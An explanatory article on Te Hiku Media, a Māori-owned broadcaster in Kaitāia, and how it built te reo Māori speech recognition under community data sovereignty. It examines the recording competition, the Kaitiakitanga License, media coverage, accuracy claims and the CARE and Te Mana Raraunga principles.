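# Te Hiku Media as a Model of Indigenous AI Governance and Data Sovereignty

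## What is Te Hiku Media, and why did it build its own speech technology?

Te Hiku Media is a charitable Māori broadcaster in Kaitāia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. It began in 1990 as a radio station and belongs to five local iwi (Māori tribes). In 2018 it started building software that turns spoken te reo Māori (the Māori language, te reo for short) into text, when assistants such as Apple's Siri could not understand the language. Te Hiku gathered the recordings itself and kept control of them and of the models it trained on them. For that reason, people with no particular interest in New Zealand now cite it as a working example of a community that governs its own AI. The United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU) does so in *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*.

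### A language the state suppressed, then funded

The British laid claim to New Zealand in 1840, and English gradually came to dominate its economy. The Native Schools Act of 1867 required teachers to instruct Māori children only in English, and schools shamed and even beat pupils who tried to speak te reo, the Māori language. Migration to the cities then broke up the communities where children might still have learned it at home. The journalist Karen Hao, in the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), reports that the share of Māori who spoke te reo fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. ITU reports that one in four still spoke it in 1960, which suggests that the decline took longer than that, though nobody disputes that it happened.

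Māori activists began to reverse the decline in the 1970s. They set up immersion schools for young children and marched for equal status with English. They also had a legal argument based on the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840 and which upholds Māori authority over their taonga. Tahu Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes taonga as treasures of tangible and intangible value. If a language is a taonga, the Crown has some duty towards it, and in 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims under the Treaty, agreed that te reo is one. The Tribunal can generally only make recommendations, and Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, notes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that the Crown carried out its five "in varying degrees". But in 1987 Parliament passed the Māori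 Language Act, which made te reo an official language, and three years later the government began to fund iwi radio stations to broadcast in it.

Te Hiku, whose full name is Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, was one of these stations. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), dates its founding to 10 December 1990. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) confirms that five iwi own it collectively: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Trustees represent the iwi. By 2021 there were 21 iwi stations across the country.

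Three people run Te Hiku. Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive, comes from Kaitāia and moved back in 2012 with his partner Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian with a background in engineering. Suzanne Duncan is the chief operating officer. She and Jones are both Māori with family ties to the region. According to *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025), Jones also chairs the tribal assembly of Te Aupōuri, one of the iwi that own Te Hiku.

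### Putting the archive online, but not on YouTube

By 2012 Te Hiku had recordings from more than twenty years of broadcasting. Mahelona counts about 1,600 of them, on hundreds of cassettes, 600 digital video tapes and 50 VHS tapes. One recording features Jones's grandmother, Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century and whose te reo had hardly been influenced by English. Jones wanted people to be able to hear such voices wherever they lived. This mattered because 84% of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North.

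Elders and other native speakers shared in the decision at a meeting Te Hiku held on 30 May 2013 at Mahimaru Marae, a traditional meeting place. Those present passed two resolutions, one to nurture the region's Māori language and one to use new technology to keep it alive. Mahelona told Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, that the elders wanted the stories online for the community instead of on "cassettes in boxes". The iwi gave permission, and Te Hiku began to digitize the recordings.

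Jones and Mahelona refused to host Te Hiku's material on YouTube or Facebook, which were free and widely used, because of the terms of use. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* explains that anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives Google the right to make derivative works from it. Google could train a machine learning model on the material and sell access to the model through its cloud business. Te Hiku concludes that Indigenous people who upload their data are ceding their rights to it. This is slightly overstated, because such terms normally leave ownership with the uploader and take a broad license to use the material. But the license was still a problem, because an elder's voice could end up in a commercial product without anyone asking the family.

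Te Hiku also complained that platforms can cut off a live stream that contains copyrighted music, and do so even when an iwi station holds a license to stream it.

So Mahelona led the building of a separate platform, which Te Hiku launched in 2014 as tehiku.nz. An app, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"), followed in 2021. Around 20 Māori stations now publish their programs there, and each controls its own material. Te Hiku still uses the big social media platforms to draw people to its own site, and it later announced its call for voice recordings on Facebook, but it would not store its archive on those platforms. A few years on, companies did come looking for Māori speech. When the language-learning company Duolingo sought data for its courses, Mahelona told the Pulitzer Center, "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

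### Data sovereignty and the colonial census

Te Hiku wanted data sovereignty. The term ordinarily means managing information according to the laws and customs of the country where it is stored. Indigenous scholars transfer this authority from the state to the people the data describe. Cormack and Kukutai define Māori data sovereignty as Māori control of Māori data to advance Māori self-determination. Māori data is data from or about Māori people, language, culture and resources, so it includes recorded interviews as well as entries in government databases.

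Kukutai, a demographer and co-founder of Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, traces the idea back to the nineteenth century, when the British fought a series of wars in which they killed thousands of Māori and confiscated their land. She told the Pulitzer Center that officials then counted the tribes in the early censuses to see how well assimilation was working. *Tallying Tribes*, which she wrote with Walling and Small-Rodriguez, two colleagues from the Waikato-Tainui iwi, gives a somewhat different motive. It dates the first official count of Māori to 1858 and the second to 1874, and describes a Crown that wanted to monitor iwi, especially those that openly challenged its authority. Many Māori saw this and resisted the count, most strongly in districts that supported the Māori King Movement and where the census takers asked about livestock and crops. Once the loss of people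 and land had weakened the iwi, the state lost interest, and it stopped collecting iwi figures after 1901.

The people who supplied the information had no say in how officials used it, whether to measure assimilation or to watch for rebellion. In *Inside the fight for Māori data sovereignty*, an interview with Mathias (2022), Kukutai concludes that rightful authority over Indigenous data lies with Indigenous people, not the state. Te Hiku applied the same reasoning to technology companies.

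### The Kōrero Māori competition

In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties. He wanted each video to have a transcript, so that a learner could hover over a local expression and see what it meant. But few people knew te reo well enough to transcribe what the elders were saying, and even for them the work was slow. Thousands of hours of archive recordings were also untranscribed. Mahelona thought of Siri and started to look into automatic speech recognition, software that turns recorded speech into text.

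Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with transcripts. Te Hiku had plenty of recordings but very few transcripts, and only the scarce experts whose time the software would save could produce more.

Jones, Mahelona and Duncan avoided this problem by starting from the text. They prepared sentences that together covered all the sounds in te reo, and asked people to read them aloud. Many beginners and intermediate speakers who could never have transcribed an elder's speech could read a sentence from a screen. Since the text already existed, every reading produced a recording with a matching transcript.

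The drawback of this method was that the readers would not sound like the people in the archive. Jones had told a digital forum in Auckland the previous November that native speakers' speech patterns differ markedly from those of second-language learners, according to Waatea News' *Computers being taught te reo* (2017). Te Hiku had first invited elders to the station to read phrases, but there were too few of them to supply all the recordings it needed.

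The public version, a website and app called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"), opened in February 2018. Visitors read a sentence on the screen, played the recording back, saved it and got another sentence. They could also rate the pronunciation in other people's recordings with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and experts in te reo listened as well. *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori* (Collins, 2018) reported 400 new users but only one hour of recordings in the first week. Mahelona thought the project needed about 200 hours, which would have taken nearly four years at that rate.

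In March Te Hiku turned the appeal into a contest between groups. Its staff contacted every Māori community organization they could find, including kapa haka (performing arts) troupes and waka ama (canoe racing) teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most recordings. Ten days later they had about 200,000 recordings from roughly 2,500 people, totaling 310 hours. Contributors averaged about eighty recordings each, but some made far more. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator, read 4,000 phrases.

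These totals include everything people submitted, regardless of quality. By 2022 the collection had grown to 505 hours, of which reviewers had checked 148. Mahelona said 17% of the recordings were poor, for example because of wrong pronunciation.

"No one could've done it except for a Māori organization," Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, told the Pulitzer Center. His claim can't be tested, because nobody has run the same contest under a technology company's name, and the prize and the rivalry between groups surely helped. But Te Hiku had been recording these communities for almost three decades, and contributors themselves brought up trust. Komene remembered the promise that Te Hiku would look after the recordings as kaitiaki and that "you still own your audio".

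A kaitiaki is a guardian who cares for something without owning it outright. The word comes from *tiaki*, to care for or keep watch over. Kaitiakitanga, the practice of guardianship, carries obligations to the ancestors a thing came from and to the descendants who will need it. In the notice for its *Kōrero Māori* app, Te Hiku Media tells contributors that every recording falls under its Kaitiakitanga License, and that it looks after the data "to ensure positive outcomes for te reo Māori". The license is Te Hiku's attempt to write guardianship into terms of use. Contributors therefore entrust their recordings to Te Hiku for a stated purpose, and Te Hiku says it does not own the data it holds.

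### From recordings to a working model

Te Hiku built its speech recognizer on DeepSpeech, an open-source system that anyone could train on a new language. DeepSpeech was published by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Jones says in *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019), published by the Wellington company Dragonfly Data Science, that Te Hiku engaged Dragonfly to help develop the tools.

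DeepSpeech is a recurrent neural network. It processes a recording in order, retains some information about what it has already processed, and estimates which letter corresponds to the sound at each moment. To adapt it, the team trained it on the volunteers' recordings. The network transcribed each recording, and the training program compared the result with the sentence the volunteer had read, then adjusted the network slightly to make the same mistake less likely. Over hundreds of hours, the network came to match the sounds of te reo to its spelling.

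A second component, the language model, learns from written text which words tend to follow others, and helps choose between guesses that sound alike. Training it required text in te reo. Two student interns spent the summer of 2017–18 helping to collect some, as one of them describes in Te Pūnaha Matatini's *Te Reo Māori in New Zealand Parliament* (2018).

Developers of English systems typically had thousands of hours of speech to train on. Te Hiku had 310, which was enough for a first model with a word error rate of 14%, according to the abstract of *Kōrero Māori*, a seminar Te Hiku gave at the University of Cambridge. The team then used the model on the archive of native speakers.

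Word error rate is the standard measure of speech recognition:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If a speaker says 50 words and the transcript gets 3 wrong and leaves 1 out, the error rate is 4 out of 50, or 8%. People often report this as 92% accuracy, which is how the first model's 14% error rate became 86% accuracy in the Pulitzer Center article. The conversion is inexact because added words also count as errors, so a bad enough transcript can have an error rate above 100%, which would make its accuracy negative. The error rate also depends on which recordings the tester picks.

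Another weakness of the measure is that it gives every error the same weight. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe two errors in a later version of Te Hiku's model. It sometimes confused *ko* and *kua*, two short words that open a sentence. The sentence was grammatical with either word, and the team was prepared to accept the error. The second error was more serious. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce the written *wh* as *h*, so *whakamua* ("forward") sounds like *hakamua*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly. The new one had a better word error rate but sometimes wrote *haka mua*, which is gibberish, and so failed on the speech of the iwi that own the station. Te Hiku's language specialists would not release it. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had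 trained the model to transcribe every *h* sound as *h*. Part of their fix was to add another 90 hours of Kōrero Māori recordings, in which volunteers from around the country had read in their own regional accents.

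## How did Te Hiku become a standard example of community-controlled AI?

People abroad cite Te Hiku for who controls its recordings and models, and hardly any of them could check one of its transcripts. They know about that control mainly from journalists. Donavyn Coffey reported on it for WIRED in 2021, in *Māori are trying to save their language from Big Tech*. Karen Hao then made Te Hiku part of a much larger argument about AI and colonialism. *Power to the People* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) relied on Coffey's report for its account of the 2018 voice recordings.

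### Hao's series on AI colonialism

While reporting for MIT Technology Review from 2019 on, Hao kept finding AI companies that went to poorer countries for cheap labor or for data that local law barely protected. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she came to see a pattern in these cases. The magazine published her series "AI Colonialism" in April 2022.

Hao sets out the thesis in the introduction, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (MIT Technology Review, 2022). European colonizers seized land, extracted resources and exploited people to enrich their own countries. Hao argues that the AI industry does something similar when it collects data from as many people as it can reach and buys labor cheaply in poorer countries. She takes the idea of "data colonialism" from *The Costs of Connection*, a 2019 book by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias.

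Hao's comparison between the AI industry and colonialism is about who gets rich and at whose expense. She does not claim that AI companies repeat colonial violence. She writes that saying so would "diminish the depth of past traumas", and she notes that the industry does not rely on mass slavery.

The series covers four countries. The South African article is about surveillance systems that track people's faces and behavior and, in Hao's view, entrench the old racial hierarchy. In Venezuela, data-labeling firms found desperate workers during an economic collapse. In Indonesia, ride-hailing drivers organized to resist the algorithms that direct their work. Te Hiku comes last, apparently because it runs its own software rather than resisting someone else's, as the Indonesian drivers do.

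Hao's article on Te Hiku, which the Pulitzer Center also carries, starts from the industry's belief that more data makes bigger models and bigger models give better results. Companies that believe this have little reason to support a language unless it has many speakers. Speakers of other languages have to use English or another dominant language for search, email and voice assistants, which speeds up the loss of small languages. Te Hiku, by contrast, had built something useful from a small amount of data that people gave willingly. Data scientists from outside the community had to ask before trying anything with it, and Jones said Te Hiku had let some go because they "just want access to our data".

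Hao also reported several reservations. Only Te Hiku had used the Kaitiakitanga License so far, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. Te Hiku had also been lucky, because te reo is close enough to English in its alphabet, sounds and word construction that tools made for English work on it, and there are enough Māori to supply both recordings and data scientists. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organizes the Indigenous AI Network, told Hao that most communities are too small for "those happy accidents". Jones and Mahelona also expected that they would one day have to work with big technology companies to get te reo onto people's phones.

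People in the field admired the idea of the license before anyone had tested it. In slides from the same year, Mahelona lists it among Te Hiku's achievements as "getting global recognition in AI/ML", which does not mean that anyone had used it. Mozilla was exploring a similar license for Common Voice, its collection of donated voice recordings, and Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told Hao she would like to see more licenses of this kind.

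### A case study, a TIME list and the end of a book

Birhane and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, asked what "participation" in AI should mean, since companies can use the word to make projects look inclusive when outsiders have no real say in them. They distinguish three purposes. People can take part to improve a model's performance, for example by labeling data, or to improve a design, as users do in a focus group. Or a community can organize the whole project around its own needs and be free to drop it. Birhane and colleagues call this third purpose "collective exploration", say it is rare in AI, and give the Māori project as an example.

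The paper adds to the journalists' accounts the idea that refusing to share data is itself a way to participate. It compares Te Hiku with Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people who built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. Masakhane's speakers also ran their own project, but they shared their data, so a company could take the results and give nothing back. Te Hiku kept its bargaining power by withholding its recordings.

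The case study is less reliable on the rules. Te Hiku wrote the Kaitiakitanga License for its own data and tools, while Te Mana Raraunga, a separate national network, published principles for Māori data in general. Birhane and colleagues name neither the license nor the network. They write that "the Māori community" established the "Māori Data Sovereignty Protocols", citing a general text on Indigenous data sovereignty. This would lead readers to conclude that Māori as a whole had adopted one set of rules in response to the recordings.

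They also report that Māori insist on building the technology themselves, but Te Hiku is more flexible. It hired Dragonfly, its chief technology officer is Hawaiian, and Leoni and colleagues count nine of the eleven people on its data science project as Indigenous.

On 5 September 2024, TIME named Jones one of the 100 most influential people in AI. In TIME's profile, *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2024), Andrew Chow praises the accuracy of Te Hiku's software and quotes Jones's warning that without control of their data, Indigenous people "will be landless in the digital world, too". Chow also lists Radio New Zealand (RNZ), the authority that runs the country's school qualifications, and a Hawaiian translation organization as new partners. Six days later, RNZ (2024) published the terms of its partnership. Nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them beyond what the parties agreed, and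 a review must check how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use. The agreement is better evidence of Te Hiku's standing than the TIME listing because it committed a national broadcaster to these terms.

Jones (2024) told the story again in *What I Learned Driving Around My Aunties*. The talk was the keynote of Indigenous in AI/ML, an event held at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

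Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* is mostly about OpenAI, but it ends with Te Hiku as a note of hope, according to the Auckland Writers Festival's *Hope in the Machine* (2026). Before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, Hao told the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, that Te Hiku's way of developing its tool "is exactly what I wish we would see all around the world". In her account, the community had resolved never to give its data to big tech, and she no longer mentioned luck. Her 2022 article was more nuanced, reporting that Te Hiku had already written a license to set the terms for partnerships with such companies.

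### How many sources are there?

Most of what the wider world has heard about Te Hiku, including much of this praise, comes from two magazine articles and Te Hiku's own leaders. Chow links to Hao's MIT Technology Review article to support the claim that the technology belongs to the Māori community and benefits it directly. Birhane and colleagues cite the WIRED article. Paris Marx, who interviewed Mahelona for the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, refers listeners to both articles. The AI Now interview and the festival session both feature Hao, and ITU quotes Jones and Mahelona.

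That means errors get repeated, though it doesn't make the story wrong. For example, Hao said the share of te reo speakers fell from 90% to 12% "within a generation". A month later, Hickey (2022), in *Karen Hao on artificial intelligence without colonialism*, gave the figures as 90% of Māori schoolchildren in 1913 and 12% of Māori in 1985. These figures are 72 years apart and describe different groups of people.

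According to the festival's notice, Hao, Jones and Mahelona were also to meet "in person for the first time" at its session on 16 May 2026. The festival wrote this in advance, and it is the only source for the claim. Most of the photographs in the 2022 article are marked "courtesy photo", the usual credit for pictures that the subject supplies, which is consistent with the claim. If the notice is right, Hao described the back room in Kaitāia without having met the two men who worked there, and would have depended heavily on what they told her. This would be understandable, since New Zealand's border was closed to most foreigners at the time.

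### How accurate is the software?

Chow wrote in TIME that Te Hiku's model transcribes te reo with 92% accuracy, "outperforming similar attempts by major international tech companies". He did not name a test, company or source. Scoop (2024) carried the same figure that month but applied it to three tools, for transcription, pronunciation feedback and text-to-speech, and called it the best in the world.

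A single accuracy figure can't cover all three programs, because a program that reads text aloud produces no transcript to check. In 2022, Hao reported that Te Hiku's synthetic voice was not yet good enough to release. Fifteen months after the TIME list, the notes to a podcast, Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), still gave "over 90% accuracy", again without identifying a test.

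The most detailed figures come from Te Hiku's own staff. Leoni and colleagues reported in May 2024 that the word error rate had fallen from 27% to 10%. The training data had grown from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the team had replaced DeepSpeech with Conformer, a newer kind of network that picks up short patterns in the sound and relates them to other parts of the recording. Because both the data and the network changed, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

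| Source | Reported figure | As a word error rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulitzer Center, 2022 | 86% accuracy, first model | 14% | Not named |
| Leoni and colleagues, May 2024 | Error rate down from 27% to 10% | 27%, then 10% | Te Hiku's own benchmark |
| TIME, September 2024 | 92% accuracy | 8% | Not named |
| Scoop, September 2024 | 92% accuracy for three tools | None for speech output | Not named |
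| Something for the People, December 2025 | Over 90% accuracy | Under 10% | Not named |

TIME's figure is believable. It implies an error rate of 8%, four months after Te Hiku reported 10%, and the team had seen further improvement after fixing the problem with *wh*.

The 27% error rate is harder to explain. The first model, trained on 310 hours of recordings, had an error rate of 14%, yet Te Hiku later gave 27% as the starting point, with about 400 hours. The tests were probably different. The Kōrero Māori volunteers read prepared sentences one at a time, and a model can transcribe more readings like these much more easily than radio interviews. If so, the rise in accuracy from 86% to 92% is a very poor measure of how much the software improved, and the drop in error rate from 27% to 10% is a better one.

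Te Hiku's team found that its model tended to drop text when a second person began to speak and resume when the first speaker returned. A test of single sentences would hardly show this, so the language specialists transcribed 60 minutes of a radio news segment in which a presenter introduces clips from two interviews, and compared the model's output with their own. The engineers then spliced together recordings of different speakers to give the model more examples of speaker changes to learn from.

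Big companies were once easy to outperform at recognizing spoken te reo Māori. For Māori Language Week in 2017, Google worked with Vodafone and the Māori Language Commission on an app to help people pronounce place names. The campaign gathered more than 67,000 names. Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022) reports that Google then told its partners its voice platform could not recognize te reo at all.

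By 2024 the companies had tools that could speak te reo Māori, and Jones complained in Scoop that they spoke it badly because no proficient speakers had worked on them. He may well be right, but his complaint is about pronunciation and doesn't show whose transcripts are better. To find out, somebody outside Te Hiku would have to test each system on the same recordings, which none of them was trained on, check the results against transcripts by fluent speakers, and report the results for elders and learners separately. TIME, Scoop and the podcast cite no such test. Even a good comparison from 2024 would be out of date by now, because the companies have released several generations of models since.

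Hao also reports that a Cook Islands researcher used Te Hiku's data as a base for a different language and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local recordings. That is too low for reliable transcripts, but it suggests that work on related languages can start with far less data than te reo needed.

### Is colonialism the right comparison?

In *Too early to tell*, a review of Hao's *Empire of AI*, Tibor Dessewffy admires her reporting but thinks she blames AI for too much. Venezuelans took up data labeling because their economy had collapsed. He argues that global capitalism produced such inequalities long before AI companies arrived, and that the companies exploited them and sometimes made them worse. The work also gave people some income and some choice, so he doesn't think "exploitation" fully describes it. He also thinks Hao is too certain about where the technology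 is heading.

Hao's earlier statements partly answer the question. In 2022 she described the communities in her series as "already impoverished by former colonial empires", so she agrees that AI did not start the problem. Her argument had changed by 2025, when she told Hendrix that she now regards each company as an empire because each claims to be morally better than its rivals and uses this claim to justify taking more data, energy and labor. On this view, the companies are responsible for choices that capitalism did not force on them.

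Her example is less convincing. She thinks ideology alone explains why researchers get million-dollar packages while Kenyan workers got $2 an hour to read violent and sexual text for OpenAI's content filter. Ordinary labor markets would explain much of that gap, which is more or less Dessewffy's point. She has a better reply to the charge of fatalism, because she ends the book with people who built AI differently.

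The comparison with colonialism fits Te Hiku better than it fits Venezuela. The Crown confiscated Māori land, schools punished children for speaking te reo, and a company that sells te reo lessons today profits from a shortage of speakers that colonization caused. But data is only partly like land, because a company that copies a recording leaves the original in the archive. The speaker's family still loses a say in how others use the recording, and any share of the proceeds.

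Māori disagree about who is exploiting their language. ITU recounts that a US translation company asked te reo speakers for voice recordings soon after the first Kōrero Māori app appeared, and that Te Hiku called this "indigenous data theft". Responding to Te Hiku's claims about the translation company Lionbridge, the commentator Karaitiana Taiuru wrote that Māori are "perhaps the biggest culprit of digital colonisation" of their own language. He pointed to dictionary publishers who charge for access, and complained that nobody speaks out until something threatens a Māori-owned business.

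The technologist Amber Craig takes the opposite view. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) describes a workshop in which Craig compares today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed the lands they came upon. She wants Māori to keep their data and treat it as a living taonga, with guardians instead of owners.

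An interviewee in Te Ao Māori News (2025) objected that a language is "not a property right" and that companies already have te reo. Craig and Te Hiku can answer the first point, since a kaitiaki doesn't claim to own what it looks after. The second is harder to answer, because Te Hiku can refuse to hand over its own archive but can't control the te reo that companies have collected elsewhere.

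## How does Te Hiku's practice compare with Te Mana Raraunga's principles and the CARE principles?

Control over data, as Indigenous scholars use the term, includes keeping an archive away from technology companies. It also covers who benefits from the data, whether the people it came from consented, and who is accountable to them. Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, published six principles for Māori data in 2018. An international group that included some of the network's members then wrote the four CARE principles for Indigenous data everywhere.

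### Where the principles came from

Te Mana Raraunga began at a meeting on 19 October 2015, and its members approved the *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter* the following April. The charter is largely about the state. The government was linking people's tax, health, education and justice records in one database, and the network could not see how this would help Māori or give them a say in running it. The charter named six Māori values to guide such decisions. In October 2018, the network's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* turned these values into specific requirements.

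| Māori principle | English heading | Main requirements | Nearest CARE principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangatiratanga | Authority | Māori control Māori data at every stage and store it in New Zealand whenever possible | Authority to control |
| Whakapapa | Relationships | Records show where data came from, why and from whom; decisions today protect future generations | Responsibility, ethics |
| Whanaungatanga | Obligations | Data holders answer to the people the data came from; group rights sometimes outweigh individual ones | Responsibility |
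| Kotahitanga | Collective benefit | Māori benefit individually and together, and gain the skills to manage data | Collective benefit |
| Manaakitanga | Reciprocity | People give free, prior and informed consent; analysis upholds their dignity | Ethics |
| Kaitiakitanga | Guardianship | Tikanga governs access and use; Māori decide which data is open and which is restricted | Authority to control, ethics |

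Work on the CARE principles followed within weeks. *Te Mana Raraunga* (Hudson and Kukutai, 2018) presented the network at a data conference in Gaborone, Botswana, that November. Maui Hudson, of the University of Waikato, also helped organize a workshop there on 8 November to draft principles for Indigenous peoples everywhere. The organizers had analyzed existing frameworks, including the Māori principles published the month before and OCAP, a Canadian set that First Nations developed in the 1990s. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which Hudson co-founded, published the CARE principles in September 2019.

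*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) reports that the workshop thought mainstream frameworks such as FAIR dealt with the data itself but left out its purpose and the people it describes. Under FAIR, researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. A dataset can meet all four requirements and still harm those people. The workshop therefore concentrated on people and purpose, which the Indigenous frameworks covered.

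Under CARE, collective benefit means Indigenous peoples gain from the data, for example through better services or new industries. Authority to control means they set the rules for the data, even when someone else holds it. Responsibility means those who work with the data must build respectful relationships and invest in the community's skills. Ethics means Indigenous peoples themselves must assess the harms, benefits and future uses. Carroll and colleagues want data holders to apply FAIR and CARE together.

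### Did Te Hiku follow these principles?

Te Hiku ran its recording competition in March 2018, seven months before Te Mana Raraunga published its principles and eighteen months before CARE came out. The competition therefore can't be an example of CARE being applied. Te Mana Raraunga's charter did already exist, and *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku's own journal article, cites it and agrees that "data is a living taonga". But the article describes Māori self-determination as "a way of life informed by tikanga Māori", and expressly not as a series of principles to follow. Te Hiku's practice probably resembles the principles because both draw on tikanga.

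The links became explicit later. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), a resource page for people who ask about its work, includes Te Mana Raraunga's principles. One of Te Hiku's licenses forbids any use that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles. Kukutai, who co-founded Te Mana Raraunga, presented Te Hiku as an example in *Science* in April 2024. She had told The Spinoff in 2022 that "true transformation" lies outside the system of government. That view may explain why the network, whose work began with government databases, took an interest in a radio station.

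In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which publishes the CARE principles, tells users of CARE to give priority to local standards where these exist. It lists both the Kaitiakitanga License and Te Mana Raraunga's principles as New Zealand resources.

Much of CARE also concerns how non-Indigenous governments and institutions, which hold most Indigenous data, should treat the people the data came from. Te Hiku is a Māori organization that holds Māori data, so it meets some of these requirements almost by definition, but its obligations to other Māori are less clear.

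### Authority to control

The Kaitiakitanga License has a separate version for each tool. The versions share an argument against open access, which is that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data. If Te Hiku made everything open, better-funded outsiders would gain the most, and Māori would let themselves be "colonised digitally".

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which other organizations' software can use Te Hiku's language tools. Te Hiku remains its guardian and may grant access to people whose intentions fit tikanga and Māori values. According to Kukutai, the license bans surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building Māori corpora, which are large collections of language data. Anyone who wants access must first sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools in these ways. How well these terms would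 hold up in court is a separate question.

The license also gives users more control over their recordings than Google's terms did. Whoever submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. The same rule applies to Kaituhi, Te Hiku's online transcription service, so an iwi station can have its archive transcribed without giving Te Hiku a right to train on it. This control is close to what the principle of rangatiratanga requires.

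However, Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* also forbids any attempt to use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. The ban is clearly meant to stop a company from running thousands of hours of speech through Kaituhi and training a rival model on the transcripts, but its wording makes no exception for Māori. Taken literally, it bars another iwi from training its own speech recognizer on its transcripts, even if the iwi is their guardian. Te Hiku might well give permission, but the iwi would have to ask, although rangatiratanga gives Māori a right to control the reuse of their data.

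Te Hiku's license covers models as well as data, whereas Te Mana Raraunga's 2018 principles mention only data. The license already covered models when the research project Tikanga in Technology extended the principles to algorithms in *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023).

Te Hiku Media may fall short of Te Mana Raraunga's principles on storage, which allow data to be kept overseas only when local storage isn't possible. Te Hiku's privacy policy for Rongo, its pronunciation app for learners, states that supporting businesses may hold and process personal information outside New Zealand, but doesn't explain why this might be necessary.

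Te Hiku also has little interest in the open-data part of what Carroll and colleagues propose. It does not openly release Māori data, and it uses tikanga to decide requests for access. This is compatible with kaitiakitanga, which lets Māori restrict data. It also means an outside researcher can't tell from the license alone whether Te Hiku will grant access.

### Collective benefit

So far, the easiest benefits to identify for Māori are the tools, which let broadcasters transcribe their archives, learners practice their pronunciation, and iwi stations reach members who have moved away. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) concludes that Te Hiku benefits Māori directly and helps other Indigenous communities build speech tools, which kotahitanga also encourages. This conclusion is an informed opinion rather than an audit. Hudson co-authored CARE and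 knows Te Hiku through his work, and the article's account of Te Hiku relies on documents, public events and those working contacts.

It is harder to tell who benefits from the money. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* promises that any benefit from the data "flows to the source of the data" and that Te Hiku reinvests it in its mission, but this reinvestment can help some sources more than others. Suppose a kapa haka group in Wellington read thousands of sentences for the competition. The group is a source of the data, but Te Hiku's mission is to nurture the Māori language "unique to the homelands" of the Far North. Better speech recognition would help both the group and the mission, while a grant to record northern elders would help the group much less.

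There may not have been much income to share. The government's Ka Hao Fund supported Kōrero Māori, and in 2019 Te Hiku won seven years of government science funding to build Papa Reo. Papa Reo was the only community-led, Māori-led project outside a university funded in that round. Public money on this scale allows Te Hiku to build tools without selling access to the recordings.

Still, the licenses for the API, Kaituhi and Rongo don't set a share of any income for contributors or commit Te Hiku to reporting what the recordings earn. Ordinary accounts show an organization's total income, not what it made from one set of recordings, so contributors have to take the promise on trust.

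### Responsibility

Te Hiku does well at investing in Indigenous people's skills, which is part of CARE's responsibility principle. Most of its data science team is Indigenous. Leoni and colleagues explain that language experts must approve each recording before the team can use it to train or test a model. The experts can remove offensive material and protect knowledge that only certain people should hear. They also choose recordings to suit the model's purpose, because a model that should sound like a native speaker needs different voices from one that has to transcribe people of all ages from many tribes.

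Te Hiku also allows only authorized staff to see the personal information of Rongo users. But its privacy policy lets it work with outside researchers, including Māori scholars, Māori language communities and universities, so some research on the recordings may involve non-staff.

Hiring Indigenous staff does not by itself make an organisation accountable to a community, and Leoni and colleagues seem to agree. They write that the work remains culturally appropriate whatever the ethnicity of the person doing it, and they attribute this to guidance from the communities where Te Hiku is based. For the people of the Far North, this guidance matches reasonably well with whanaungatanga, which makes data holders accountable to the people who supplied the data.

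### Ethics

Under CARE's ethics principle, Indigenous people should judge harms and benefits by their own values. Te Hiku did so when it held back a speech recognizer that sometimes transcribed *whakamua* as *haka mua*, even though that version had a lower word error rate than the previous one.

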